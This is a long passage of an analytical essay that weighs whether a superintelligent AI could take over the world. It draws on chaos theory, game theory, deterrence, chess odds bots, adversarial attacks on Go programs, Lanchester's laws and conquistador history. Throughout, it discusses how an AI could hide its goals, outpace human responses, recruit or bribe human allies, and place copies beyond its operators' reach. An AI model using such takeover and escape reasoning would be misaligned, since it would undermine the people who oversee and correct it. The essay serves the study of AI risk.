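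Barak and Edelman's evidence about people comes from Swedish army tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above it and earned three times as much as the doctors. They argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests another explanation: companies may accept slightly less intelligence in return for qualities such as charisma. Intelligence also helps with finding good rules of thumb, which is difficult. AI Impacts concludes that the gap in skill may be smaller than people expect, but that Barak and Edelman haven't shown it to be close to zero.

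Barak and Edelman also doubted that developers could easily train long-term planners. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and learns from the rewards it gets. If each step carries a 5% chance of a dead end, only about 0.6% of attempts at a 100-step task reach the reward, which leaves the system very little to learn from. This argument has held up less well than their others. In 2022 they wrote that the method had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Models can now complete 32-step attacks on simulated networks, though taking over the world would presumably require many more steps.

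The main trouble with arguing from chaos is that an agent can often steer without predicting far ahead. A driver on a mountain road doesn't plan every turn of the wheel before leaving home. In the earlier example, where errors double every two days, an uncorrected error grows about a thousandfold in 20 days. As long as someone measures and corrects it every day, it grows by only about 41% before each correction.

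Physical systems behave this way too. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, although they would have to adjust their efforts daily. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, in which one rod hangs from the end of another and the motion can be chaotic. Vibrating it fast enough holds it upright without anyone having to forecast how it would have swung. The same post points out that an argument from chaos can prove too much, since humans also live in an unpredictable world and still carry out plans.

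An agent can also pick plans that work in many possible futures, such as acquiring servers in a dozen countries, which would be useful to an AI whoever won the next election. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* made this point about a capable AI asked for a plan, and a commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* added that better control over outcomes reduces the need for accurate long-range forecasts.

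To steer, though, the AI has to see how things are going and be able to push hard enough when they go wrong. It could do little of either while hiding, and each correction would give people another chance to notice it. Chaos rules out stories in which an AI makes a remark to its guard that sets off a long chain of events ending with factories under its control. The AI also couldn't rehearse the conversation on a perfect simulation of the guard. AI Impacts says that, where a brain's activity is chaotic, a copy would typically stop matching the original in less than a second. But the AI could still learn how guards usually respond, which is about as much as a human con artist knows.

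An AI needs only one long-term scheme that works, as a reader of Barak and Edelman's essay pointed out, but it would have to recognize that scheme beforehand, and unpredictability makes that hard. Speed seems more dangerous than long-term planning. A machine could beat a person at pinball by reacting faster, or by hitting the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board, even if neither could predict the ball's path ten bounces ahead. Even if Barak and Edelman are right about ten-year plans, an AI might still win by responding to each new situation before people did.

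### Randomized play

Being unpredictable can also protect the less intelligent side. In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal them. The matcher wins a penny if the coins are the same and loses a penny if they differ. Suppose the matcher is a superintelligence that shows heads with probability p, and its human opponent shows heads with probability q. The matcher's average winnings per round are

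(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

If the human shows heads at random exactly half the time, the second bracket is zero, so the matcher wins nothing on average. This holds whatever the matcher knows about psychology and however many earlier rounds it has studied.

In 1928, John von Neumann proved a general version of this for any game in which two players each have a finite list of strategies and one side's gain is the other's loss. Every such game has a value, and each side can randomize among its strategies in a way that secures at least its share of that value on average, however clever the opponent is.

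People are bad at making random choices unaided. When asked to make up a series of coin tosses, they tend to switch between heads and tails too often. In a game of matching pennies, a matcher who always bet on a switch would win an average of 20 pennies in 100 rounds against someone who switched 60% of the time, and an AI would probably find subtler patterns. The remedy is to toss a real coin and follow the result. The AI must not see the result in advance, so using a random number from a phone it has hacked would be worse than choosing unaided. Generals may also find it difficult to follow the coin when the result looks like a stupid move.

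The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) writes in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that even a perfect intelligence would lose in war "a significant portion of the time", because adversaries learn to avoid being predictable. He cites the German conquest of France in 1940. Germany deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come, but if Allied generals had realized sooner and sent forces toward the Ardennes, they might have cut off and encircled the German army. An AI could perhaps have identified the best gamble available, but it could still have lost.

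However, the result that randomizing guarantees may be poor. Suppose humans have one team of guards for ten equally important power stations. An AI attacks one station at a time, and the attack succeeds unless the guards are there. If the guards choose their station at random each time, they will stop 10% of attacks, and no AI can reduce that figure by outguessing them. But if the AI also chooses at random, the humans can't raise it. The chance that they stop three attacks in a row is one in a thousand. With nine teams, they would stop 90% of attacks. Randomizing prevents the AI from using its intelligence to lower the share of attacks the humans stop, but that share still depends on how many teams they have. Weisiger's "significant portion" is therefore a reasonable expectation for fairly even contests but may be far too optimistic for uneven ones.

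Von Neumann's guarantee also covers only the strategies on the list. The AI might bribe the guards, or disable software that all ten stations use. If the humans never considered these moves, their randomizing guarantees nothing against them. Superior intelligence would probably help most in finding moves that the other side has overlooked. Weisiger hopes the AI would overlook things too, since current AI systems solve hard problems and then fail at easy ones, and a military AI might have blind spots that a motivated enemy could find.

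### Prepared defense and political resistance

Weisiger's other doubts concern obstacles that would remain even if an AI guessed right every time. He is writing about states that use AI against other states, so some of his points may not apply to an AI acting for itself.

Weisiger begins with the battlefield, where modern firepower destroys troops who gather in one place. Defenders spread out, hide, and give up ground to gain time, so an attacker who breaks through one position soon meets another. An AI with excellent simulations could find the route through with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy. Weisiger writes that "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense". He is similarly confident about air gapping, which means keeping critical computers disconnected from outside networks.

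These defenses help less against an attacker that is already inside. If people had given an AI work in the power grid or the army's supply system, it would have no front line to cross. An air gap also fails if the AI persuades someone to carry a file across it. Strong defenses could protect an AI, too. Weisiger expects well-supplied positions to become even harder to take once they use advanced AI, and humans would face that difficulty if an AI ever had a fortified headquarters like the one Karnofsky describes.

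Nuclear weapons are the clearest limit on what one state could do to another with AI. According to Weisiger, hiding them is easier than finding them, launching them is easier than stopping them, and a single one that gets through can do intolerable damage. If a country has 200 warheads and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each, at least one warhead survives about 87% of the time. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.95% chance against each. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting such a strike.

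Each weapon's chances of surviving might not be independent, though. An AI that broke into the command system could disable many warheads together, and one whose sensors could see through the oceans could find every submarine. Weisiger mentions such proposals and accepts that they would bring a large advantage, but thinks the risk from even one surviving weapon would still deter an attack.

Deterrence works less well against an AI acting on its own than against a government, because a newly emerged AI has no cities to lose, and a missile aimed at its computers would land in a country full of people. An AI that depended on human industry would still have good reason to avoid a nuclear war, which would destroy much of the electricity and chip production it needs. That reason would weaken as the AI learned to supply itself. Humans might also not know whom to threaten. If the AI acted through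 one government, or made its attacks look like the work of one, two nuclear powers might end up deterring each other while the AI carried on.

Over time, opponents also develop countermeasures. As drones became more important in Ukraine, both sides responded with electronic jamming and netting. Weisiger argues that any technology that gives one side a big advantage becomes an obvious target for the other, and that no system survives long under modern firepower. Even an army that used AI well would keep losing equipment, and could fight only as fast as its factories replaced what it lost. An AI acting for itself would be even more constrained, because it would start with no factories.

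But people need time to see a new weapon and work out how to counter it. If a superintelligence hid until it could win with one strike, as MIRI expects, nobody would have time to build a defense. Counter-innovation protects humans only in a longer conflict, and only while they can counter new weapons about as fast as the AI can invent them.

Even a complete military victory may not give the winner what it wants. Weisiger points out that the United States had ample military strength in Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't impose the kind of government it preferred. He doubts that any message, however well an AI worded it, could convince soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. The persuasion experiments don't contradict him, because at most £1 was at stake in them. He adds that people would probably resist harder if they suspected a message was AI propaganda.

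How far this protects humanity depends on what the AI needs from people. If it needed them to run mines and power stations, they could strike, work slowly or sabotage the equipment, as people under occupation have often done in guerrilla wars. The United States needed Afghans to accept a government, so it could not ignore them. An AI with machines to do all its work might want only the land and the electricity, and it would not have to govern anyone to get them.

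## Skill against material in games and combat models

A large enough advantage in people and machines should beat a cleverer opponent, but finding out how large requires measuring both skill and material. This is possible in chess because players have numerical skill ratings and can remove pieces before the game, which is called playing at odds. At knight odds, for example, the stronger player starts without one of their knights.

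### Elo ratings and an amateur's experiment

Chess federations rate players with the Elo system, in which the gap between two ratings predicts the result. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A player who is 400 points ahead expects about 0.91, or ten points for every one the opponent scores, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. An international master has a rating of about 2400, and Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, about 2850.

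In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used this scale to find out how much material an amateur needs against a superhuman program. titotal was rated roughly 1100, and the program, Stockfish 14, was rated at an estimated 3549. The formula gives the amateur a nominal chance of about one in 1.3 million across that gap of 2,449 points. A chess player who replied to Blass, in *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, warned that Elo was not designed for such large gaps, and titotal thought the true chance was probably even lower, about the same as that of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish.

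titotal then removed pieces from Stockfish's side.

| Stockfish plays without | titotal's extra material | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A queen | 30% | About 90% (10 games) |
| Two bishops | 18% | About 50% (a handful of games) |
| A rook | 14% | About 2% (about 50 games) |
| A knight | 8% | 0% (a few games) |

These samples are small, so nine wins in ten games could come from a true win rate anywhere between about 55% and 99%, and one win in fifty from any rate up to about 11%. But those ranges don't overlap, so the difference in results between a queen and a rook is not just luck.

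With an extra queen, titotal played cautiously and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, so titotal started with 39 points against 30. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the count becomes 27 against 18, and the advantage grows from 30% to 50% even though the losses were equal. Stockfish also has fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook was much less useful, because rooks start in the corners and usually do little until late in the game. In effect, titotal played the opening on equal terms with Stockfish, and had lost most of the advantage by the time the rook could be used. Human armies and factories would be similarly unhelpful in a conflict with an AI if people couldn't use them until it was nearly over.

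To score 90% against Stockfish in ordinary chess, a player would need a rating of about 3900, so the queen was worth about 2,800 points to titotal. It would have been worth much less to a beginner. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 points when the weaker player is near international master level, about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Weak players lose pieces by accident so often that they soon lose the extra one too. *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level* (2022), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, also found in tests with Stockfish that the effect of removing a piece depends strongly on the player's rating.

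So the value of humanity's material advantage depends on how well humans would use it. It could decide the outcome if people handle real conflicts about as well as a careful amateur plays chess, but it might hardly help if they handle them only as well as an eight-year-old plays. We can't tell from chess which comparison is closer.

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity to an amateur facing a grandmaster. Miles thought the details of such a fight were not worth discussing, since nobody should expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal's reply is that the same reasoning would make Stockfish the obvious winner at queen odds, where it lost nine games in ten. The reply is correct as far as it goes. titotal doesn't claim that 30% more people or weapons would be enough in a war, and draws the further conclusion that humans working with a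 weaker AI they can control might defeat a much more intelligent one that has few resources.

### Programs that play for human mistakes

titotal's results turned out to depend heavily on the choice of Stockfish, which looks for the move that works best against strong replies. Suppose it is losing and has two options. A safe move loses slowly whatever the opponent does. A trap loses at once if the opponent finds the one correct reply, but wins otherwise. Against perfect play both moves lose, and the safe one lasts longer, so Stockfish plays it. If the opponent would miss the correct reply 70% of the time, the trap is obviously better.

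*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) measured this effect in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program. Playing without a queen against a fixed opponent, Leela won the following share of its games.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

In an ordinary search, the program spends more and more of its time on the opponent's best replies. Beyond a certain depth, it starts to play as it would in a normal game, and its results in odds games get worse. Search-contempt stops that process early. After examining an opponent's position a set number of times, the program fixes the probability of each reply and draws from those probabilities for the rest of the search. The simulated opponent therefore keeps making mistakes while the program keeps improving its own moves. Some extra depth helped the ordinary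 search too, but searching deeper kept helping only when the program also modelled its opponent more realistically.

Leela's volunteers also train networks for odds games. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, says they have trained each network on between 100,000 and 500,000 games, typically played between normal Leela and a network that imitates human players. One of the trainers adds that the human-imitating network always has the full set of pieces, so the new network learns which good moves people tend to miss. The resulting bots are still fairly crude. According to a comment by Kaufman quoted in Restrepo (2025), *Does Leela Odds bots know to play in a different way*, the bots don't adjust for the clock or the individual opponent, and they assume a fixed level of skill for each handicap.

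Even so, they quickly passed the older programs. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) compares one of them with Komodo Dragon, an earlier program that won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters. Leela's results against strong players have been much better.

| Year | Bot's handicap | Time for each human player | Opposition | Result for the bot |
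|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| 2025 | Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| 2025 | Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players in Jerusalem | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| 2026 | Queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | Lost by 14 points to 20 |

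All of these figures come from the bots' own project, whose members chose which matches to write up and calculated the ratings themselves. Anyone can replay many of the games on the chess site Lichess. The handicaps also don't always rank as expected. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura lost a blitz match 14 to 2 when the bot was missing only a knight, and was surprised that the missing rook didn't help him more.

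The Jerusalem event is the best evidence because the humans had time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes how strong players met at a chess club on November 29, 2025, with prize money to make them play seriously and arrangements that ruled out cheating. The bot played at blitz speed on a home computer, with up to 12 games running at once. It scored 22 points out of 31 at rook odds. Since the players' average rating was 2166, the Elo formula puts its performance at

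2166 + 400 × log₁₀(22/9) ≈ 2321.

Against players with a chess title, who were stronger, the figure was 2417. Humans had to play almost perfectly to beat the bot at rook odds. Every winner had a Lichess accuracy score of at least 97%, and some players lost with scores above 90%.

From these games and others, the project estimates that a human rated about 2400 would have even chances against the bot in a slow game at rook odds, and a human rated about 2600 would have even chances at knight odds. The knight-odds estimate rests on less evidence, since the Jerusalem event included only two knight-odds games, both of which the bot won. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), a forum thread, reports that grandmaster Joel Benjamin led an earlier version of the bot 4 to 3 with one game left in a slow knight-odds match in January 2025, a month before the project added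 Joshi's search method.

The humans did much worse when they had less time. In 59 rook-odds games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, nearly all at blitz speed, the bot performed at 2909, which is 588 points higher than in Jerusalem. Part of this gap may come from the bot's tendency to do better against stronger opponents, because it lets weaker ones draw early. Counting only the titled players in Jerusalem reduces the gap to about 490 points. Either way, an opponent that can force people to decide quickly needs much less material to beat them.

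The bots have also made queen odds harder for amateurs. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, which announced the project's queen-odds bot, presented the larger handicaps as a challenge for lower-rated players. By December 2025, a human needed to be close to international master strength to break even with the bot in blitz. If that means a rating of 2400, and slow play lowers the rating needed by 600 points to 1800, a player rated 1100 would score only about 2% in slow games. With the same extra queen against Stockfish, titotal scored about 90%. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that titotal's result reflects a weakness of Stockfish more than a limit on what skill can overcome.

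Some handicaps are still too large for the bots. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to outscore a bot over 30 consecutive blitz games. The bot started each game without its queen, and the human started without a knight. After 300 games against strong players, the bot had scored over 86%, so the project gave the humans an extra second per move. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower speed, and only Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, outscored the bot.

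The chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that blitz games prove little because people blunder so easily when they have no time (Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*). Kaufman agreed that the bot's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games. Another participant in the thread pointed out that at such odds the bot can't win, or even draw, unless the human makes a serious mistake. But people also make serious mistakes in real emergencies, and an AI might be able to choose the moments when they have least time to think.

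Nobody has shown that a program can give rook odds to the very best players in slow chess. A month before the Jerusalem event, a participant in Blass's thread wrote that with anything more than a knight missing, "the computer is toast". The strongest player to receive rook odds in Jerusalem was rated 2463, so this forecast about top players may still be right.

An AI planning a takeover would also lack the practice the bots had. Their networks learned from hundreds of thousands of complete games, and losing had no consequences outside the game. An AI could rehearse parts of a plan, such as a conversation or a break-in, but it could not play out the whole conflict many times to see how humanity responded.

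### Weak spots in superhuman Go programs

Exploiting an opponent's habits can also work for the weaker player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program by having it play KataGo repeatedly and letting it use KataGo's network to predict its replies. This took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

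The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and trained a new attacker, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it, because KataGo did not detect the danger in time. The new attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without computer help.

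The attacking program was generally bad at Go and lost to amateurs, but it could beat KataGo, which beats professionals, who would easily beat the attacker. Elo ratings cannot describe this circle, because each player's rating would have to be higher than the next player's. The formula that gave titotal one chance in 1.3 million assumes skill lies on a single scale, but a weaker player who knows a particular flaw in a stronger opponent may do far better than the ratings predict.

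Later defenses mostly failed. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three. In the first, KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training, after which the original attacker stopped winning. But a newly trained attacker found a different trick and won 91% of games against the version from December 2023. Another attacker used a larger ring to beat the version from May 2024 in 56% of games, even with KataGo searching 65,536 positions per move. The second defense trained attackers and defenders against each other for nine rounds, but a fresh attacker then beat the final defender in 81% of games, using less than 5% as much computing power as the defender. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another type, which ring attacks could also beat.

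The defenses stopped the attacks they were designed for, and some of the new attacks worked less well when KataGo searched further. These results cover programs from 2022 to 2024, so a later program may have fixed the flaw. But the results show that a system can be far better than any human on average and still fail in a way that a novice could learn to avoid.

Humans would probably have a better chance of finding such a flaw in a hostile superintelligence before it escaped. The Go researchers could query their copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and it stayed the same between games. Developers have similar access to an AI running on their own computers, and can test the same model millions of times. They would lose much of this advantage once the AI had escaped and could retrain itself. The AI could also look for human blind spots, as Leela's bots did successfully using networks that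 only imitated people.

### Lanchester's laws

The trade-off between quality and numbers is easier to write down for soldiers with similar weapons than for chess pieces, because the soldiers can be counted without giving each a different value. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, and M. Osipov, writing in a Russian military journal, independently worked out this trade-off during the First World War.

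Suppose an army of A soldiers fights an army of B soldiers. Each soldier in the first army puts α enemies out of action per minute, and each soldier in the second puts β out of action. If everyone has a gun and can aim at any enemy, each army's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA.

Multiply the first equation by αA and the second by βB. Both right-hand sides are now −αβAB, so αA² and βB² fall at the same rate as the battle goes on. The difference between them,

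αA² − βB²,

therefore never changes. Whichever army has the larger value at the start still has soldiers when the other has none. An army's fighting strength is thus its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers, a result known as the square law. A force outnumbered three to one needs nine times the quality to be an even match.

A larger army has two advantages, because it fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more people. If 300 soldiers fight 100 of equal quality, the larger army wins with about 283 survivors (√(300² − 100²)). If the smaller army's soldiers were four times as good, it would still lose, but only about 224 of its enemies would survive. The smaller army also becomes more outnumbered as the fight continues, much as titotal's advantage grew with each exchange of pieces.

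In a mountain pass where soldiers can fight only one against one, extra soldiers have to wait their turn. The quantity αA − βB then stays constant, and strength is quality multiplied by numbers. Under this linear law, a force outnumbered three to one needs only three times the quality. The law also applies when both sides fire without aiming into an area full of enemies, since the larger army offers more targets. Analysts of modern war sometimes compromise by raising numbers to the power 1.5, in which case the outnumbered force needs about 5.2 times the quality.

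An outnumbered AI would therefore prefer to fight where the linear law applies. If humans had ten times as many drones and all of them could attack at once, the AI's drones would have to be 100 times as effective to match them. In a narrow space that admitted one drone from each side at a time, ten times would be enough. An AI that had caught up in numbers would benefit from the square law instead, because doubling its drones would strengthen it as much as making each one four times as effective. The AI's intelligence enters the equations only through α and β, as better aim or better machines, and even a million copies of it would have no fighting strength without weapons.

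The laws work best for a steady exchange of fire in which each shot hits one target. Whole armies rarely fight at once, and a single artillery shell or nuclear weapon can kill many people, so neither law is suited to predicting a war. Biologists have tested the square law on fighting ants and found that it fitted some species but not fire ants.

### What the games and equations leave out

In chess, both players can see the whole board, but an AI could hide its goals, or even the existence of a conflict, until it expected to win. This difference mostly favors the AI. Humans might also have secrets, such as monitoring that the AI didn't know about, but the AI would already have read much of what people have written about themselves and their institutions.

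Chess players can't invent new pieces during a game, and the soldiers in Lanchester's model never get better weapons. Real opponents can invent new weapons and improve old ones, which favors whichever side does better research and can also manufacture the results. An AI might have the better designs while humans had nearly all the factories. A weapon that destroys many targets at once would also make numbers matter less. That could help an outnumbered AI with an engineered disease, or help humans if most of the AI's copies ran in one place. titotal remarks that it is "somewhat hard to outthink a missile headed for your server farm", though a reader replied that the AI might be the one launching the missile.

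Chess pieces don't change sides either. titotal lists defection as a factor favoring the more intelligent party, presumably because that party would be better at bribery and persuasion. Under the square law, a few defectors make a large difference. If ten soldiers switch sides between two equal armies of 100 soldiers each, leaving 110 against 90, the larger army is about 49% stronger. But an AI's allies, including other AIs, could defect too, and early on humans would have much more to offer them.

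Turn-taking hides most of an AI's advantage in speed. Leela has to wait for its opponent's move however quickly it finds its own, whereas an AI attacking a computer network could act hundreds of times before anyone responded. Humans could sometimes gain time, though, for example by disconnecting the network while they worked out what was happening.

Both sides in a chess game also have to start at the same time, and Lanchester's armies begin with everyone in range. An attacker who can choose when to fight may be able to fight a larger enemy one part at a time. Suppose 100 soldiers fight 300, but in three successive groups of 100. Fighting each group uses up 100² units of the smaller army's strength, or 3 × 100² in total, so its soldiers need to be just over three times as good instead of nine. An AI that could disable one company or government at a time, without alarming the others, would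 get the same benefit.

Humans would gain even more from choosing when to fight, because the AI is weakest at the beginning, and titotal's case for human victory relies on people discovering it then. But one reader objected that detecting an AI's lies is itself a contest that favors the more intelligent side.

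## Conquests and wars between unequal sides

Unlike chess, wars between human societies involve lying, bribery and changing sides, and very small forces have sometimes won them. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020), Kokotajlo uses three examples to argue that an AI could take over the world without being vastly superior to its opponents. Political scientists have also studied wars that powerful states lost to much weaker ones.

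### Three conquests

| Conqueror | Force | What he faced | How he won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–1521 | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons at the start | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Took the emperor hostage, then led an uprising of peoples who resented Aztec rule |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 soldiers at the start | The Inca empire, which was much larger | Captured the emperor at a meeting, then ruled through him and other Incas |
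| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 soldiers | Rich states around the Indian Ocean | Attacked ports from the sea, with help from local allies |

Cortés destroyed his ships so that his men could not retreat, then marched to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, an island city of more than 200,000 people. The emperor received Cortés, who took him hostage in the emperor's own palace. The expedition was illegal, and when a Spanish force twice the size of his own landed to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. In the summer of 1520, a revolt drove the Spaniards out of the capital with heavy losses. They took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city whose people were already thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs, and organized a wider uprising. For the final assault in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000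 to 300,000 Aztecs. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

Pizarro got close to the Inca emperor by promising he came in peace. At their meeting, his men killed the emperor's attendants and captured the emperor. The Inca army held back, probably because it was confused by the guns and afraid for the emperor's life. Pizarro gave orders through his captive for months, then killed him and allied with some Inca generals to take the capital, Cuzco. A later puppet ruler, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the city. Spain did not fully control the region until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

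Afonso's campaign is especially useful to Kokotajlo because neither plague nor civil war helped him, and his enemies had more cannons in several battles. Portuguese ships, armor and guns were only somewhat better. However, Afonso wanted only the ports from which Portugal could control trade, and did not try to conquer the empires behind them.

Kokotajlo infers that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, even with a tiny share of the world's resources, only slightly better technology and cunning, little knowledge of the place, and members fighting each other. He concludes that a small AI taking over the world "in mildly favorable circumstances" is more plausible than people tend to think. The AI might not need new physical technology, since better software for drones, hacking, military intelligence and propaganda could be enough.

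Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain the conquests. He thinks 500 local warriors would probably not have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he guessed that guns had mattered less than steel armor, horses and steel weapons, though he was only 20% confident in his exact ranking. He suggests that the conquests also depended on the invaders' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa.

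### Disease, allies and reinforcements

In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease, the main cause of the conquests. Barnett had read the historian Alfred Crosby, the geographer Jared Diamond and the journalist Charles Mann, and concluded that historians mostly attribute the American conquests to smallpox and other diseases, against which Europeans had some immunity and Native Americans had none. According to Diamond, smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did, and around 1526 it killed their emperor and then his chosen heir, which started the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Barnett thought the lesson for AI was to worry about engineered pandemics, and that the conquests showed little about small advantages in strategy.

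Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had destroyed 90% of the Indigenous Americans' strength, a force facing odds of 10,000 to 1 would still have faced odds of 1,000 to 1. Barnett answered that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people stops working properly, so it loses far more than nine-tenths of its power. Lanchester's square law also suggests that Kokotajlo underestimated the loss of strength, since under that law an army that loses 90% of its soldiers loses 99% of its fighting strength. But Kokotajlo thought the death rate at the time of the conquests was closer to 50%, comparable to that of the Black Death, and he doubted that the Black Death had let small bands of adventurers take over European governments.

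The order of events settles part of this dispute. In Mexico, smallpox arrived after Cortés had captured the emperor and allied with the Tlaxcalans, so it can't explain those early successes, though it may help explain why Tenochtitlán fell. In Peru, smallpox arrived before Pizarro, who might otherwise have met a united empire. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew this concession after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that he now knew much more but that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

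Barnett also pointed out that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had technology no better than that of the Aztecs or Incas. Africans had immunity to Old World diseases, and Europeans needed quinine to survive malaria. Kokotajlo replied that if disease kept Europeans out, Africa doesn't show that better weapons and cunning could fail. That's a fair reply, but it also means that disease helped the invaders in America and the defenders in Africa, and the side it helped did better in both places. Afonso's ports are the only exception to this pattern.

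Local allies are a stronger reason to doubt that 500 men defeated an empire. Spaniards made up about 0.5% to 1.2% of the army in the final assault on Tenochtitlán. Estimates range from the Aztecs outnumbering the attackers by nearly four to one to the attackers outnumbering the Aztecs by two and a half to one, so the battle may have been fairly even militarily. The Spaniards' political achievement was more surprising, since about 1,000 of them ended up ruling the people who had done most of the fighting for them.

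This part of the story arguably supports Kokotajlo. When a commenter on Grace's summary objected that local rebels had joined the Spaniards in large numbers, Kokotajlo replied that an AI could get such help too. The English East India Company got similar help in Bengal in 1757, when it won the Battle of Plassey after persuading Mir Jafar, a senior commander on the other side, to betray his ruler. The company went on to govern a large part of India, which also weakens Grace's point that corporations haven't taken over the world.

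The Spaniards used resentments that already existed. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and could reasonably have thought that they were using Cortés. An AI would also find many existing conflicts among humans, and could offer to help one side. Its allies would have to believe that winning would leave them better off, though, and they might doubt this if they knew that the Tlaxcalans came under Spanish rule after helping to defeat the Aztecs.

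As Kokotajlo says, Spain and Portugal sent only a small part of their strength. The Aztecs and Incas also had no way of attacking Spain, so even a complete local victory would not have stopped more ships from coming. Manco Inca destroyed four Spanish columns and still lost. A newly emerged AI would have no such source of reinforcements unless it had already put copies of itself somewhere safe. If its operators destroyed its only data center, nothing would arrive to replace it.

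### Experience and intelligence

There is no reason to think that the conquerors were more intelligent than the people they conquered. Russell compares humans with gorillas, whose minds are very different from ours, but Spaniards and Aztecs had the same kind of mind. The conquests can therefore show what a gap in weapons, experience or information might do, but not a gap in intellect. Kokotajlo connects the two by suggesting that an intelligence advantage might give an AI the same benefits that experience gave Cortés.

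When Pizarro met the Inca emperor, he knew that Cortés had captured an emperor in Mexico thirteen years earlier and that it had worked. The emperor's advisers probably knew nothing about it. A cleverer adviser might have been more suspicious of the visitors, but an ordinary one who had heard the news from Mexico would have known what to fear. Information can thus make up for lower intelligence. People facing an AI would have some relevant information, because they have written for decades about machines that feign obedience and can study earlier systems that tried it, though neither they nor the AI would have experience of a real takeover.

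Kokotajlo argues that if the conquerors were no more cunning than their opponents, his conclusion is even stronger, because they won with fewer advantages. This holds only if luck, disease or local politics didn't make up for the missing advantage, since an AI couldn't count on having the same luck.

Most of the evidence for the conquerors' cunning also comes from the conquerors themselves. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that the Spaniards left extensive letters and memoirs that presented an exploitative project as a just war and portrayed the local people as childlike. A commander who wanted a reward from his king had an incentive to describe an alliance as his own idea, even if the Tlaxcalans had proposed it. Kokotajlo's claim that the locals badly misjudged the invaders while the invaders judged them well may be true, but we would expect the conquerors to write that whether or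 not it was.

### Why powerful states lose small wars

After 1945, colonial powers lost a series of wars to opponents with far fewer weapons. France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with a local army of about 15,000, but lost it in 1954 despite having nearly 200,000 soldiers there. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) explains such defeats by what each side stood to lose. The Vietnamese could not invade France, so the war was limited for France, but it was total for the Vietnamese, who lived under occupation.

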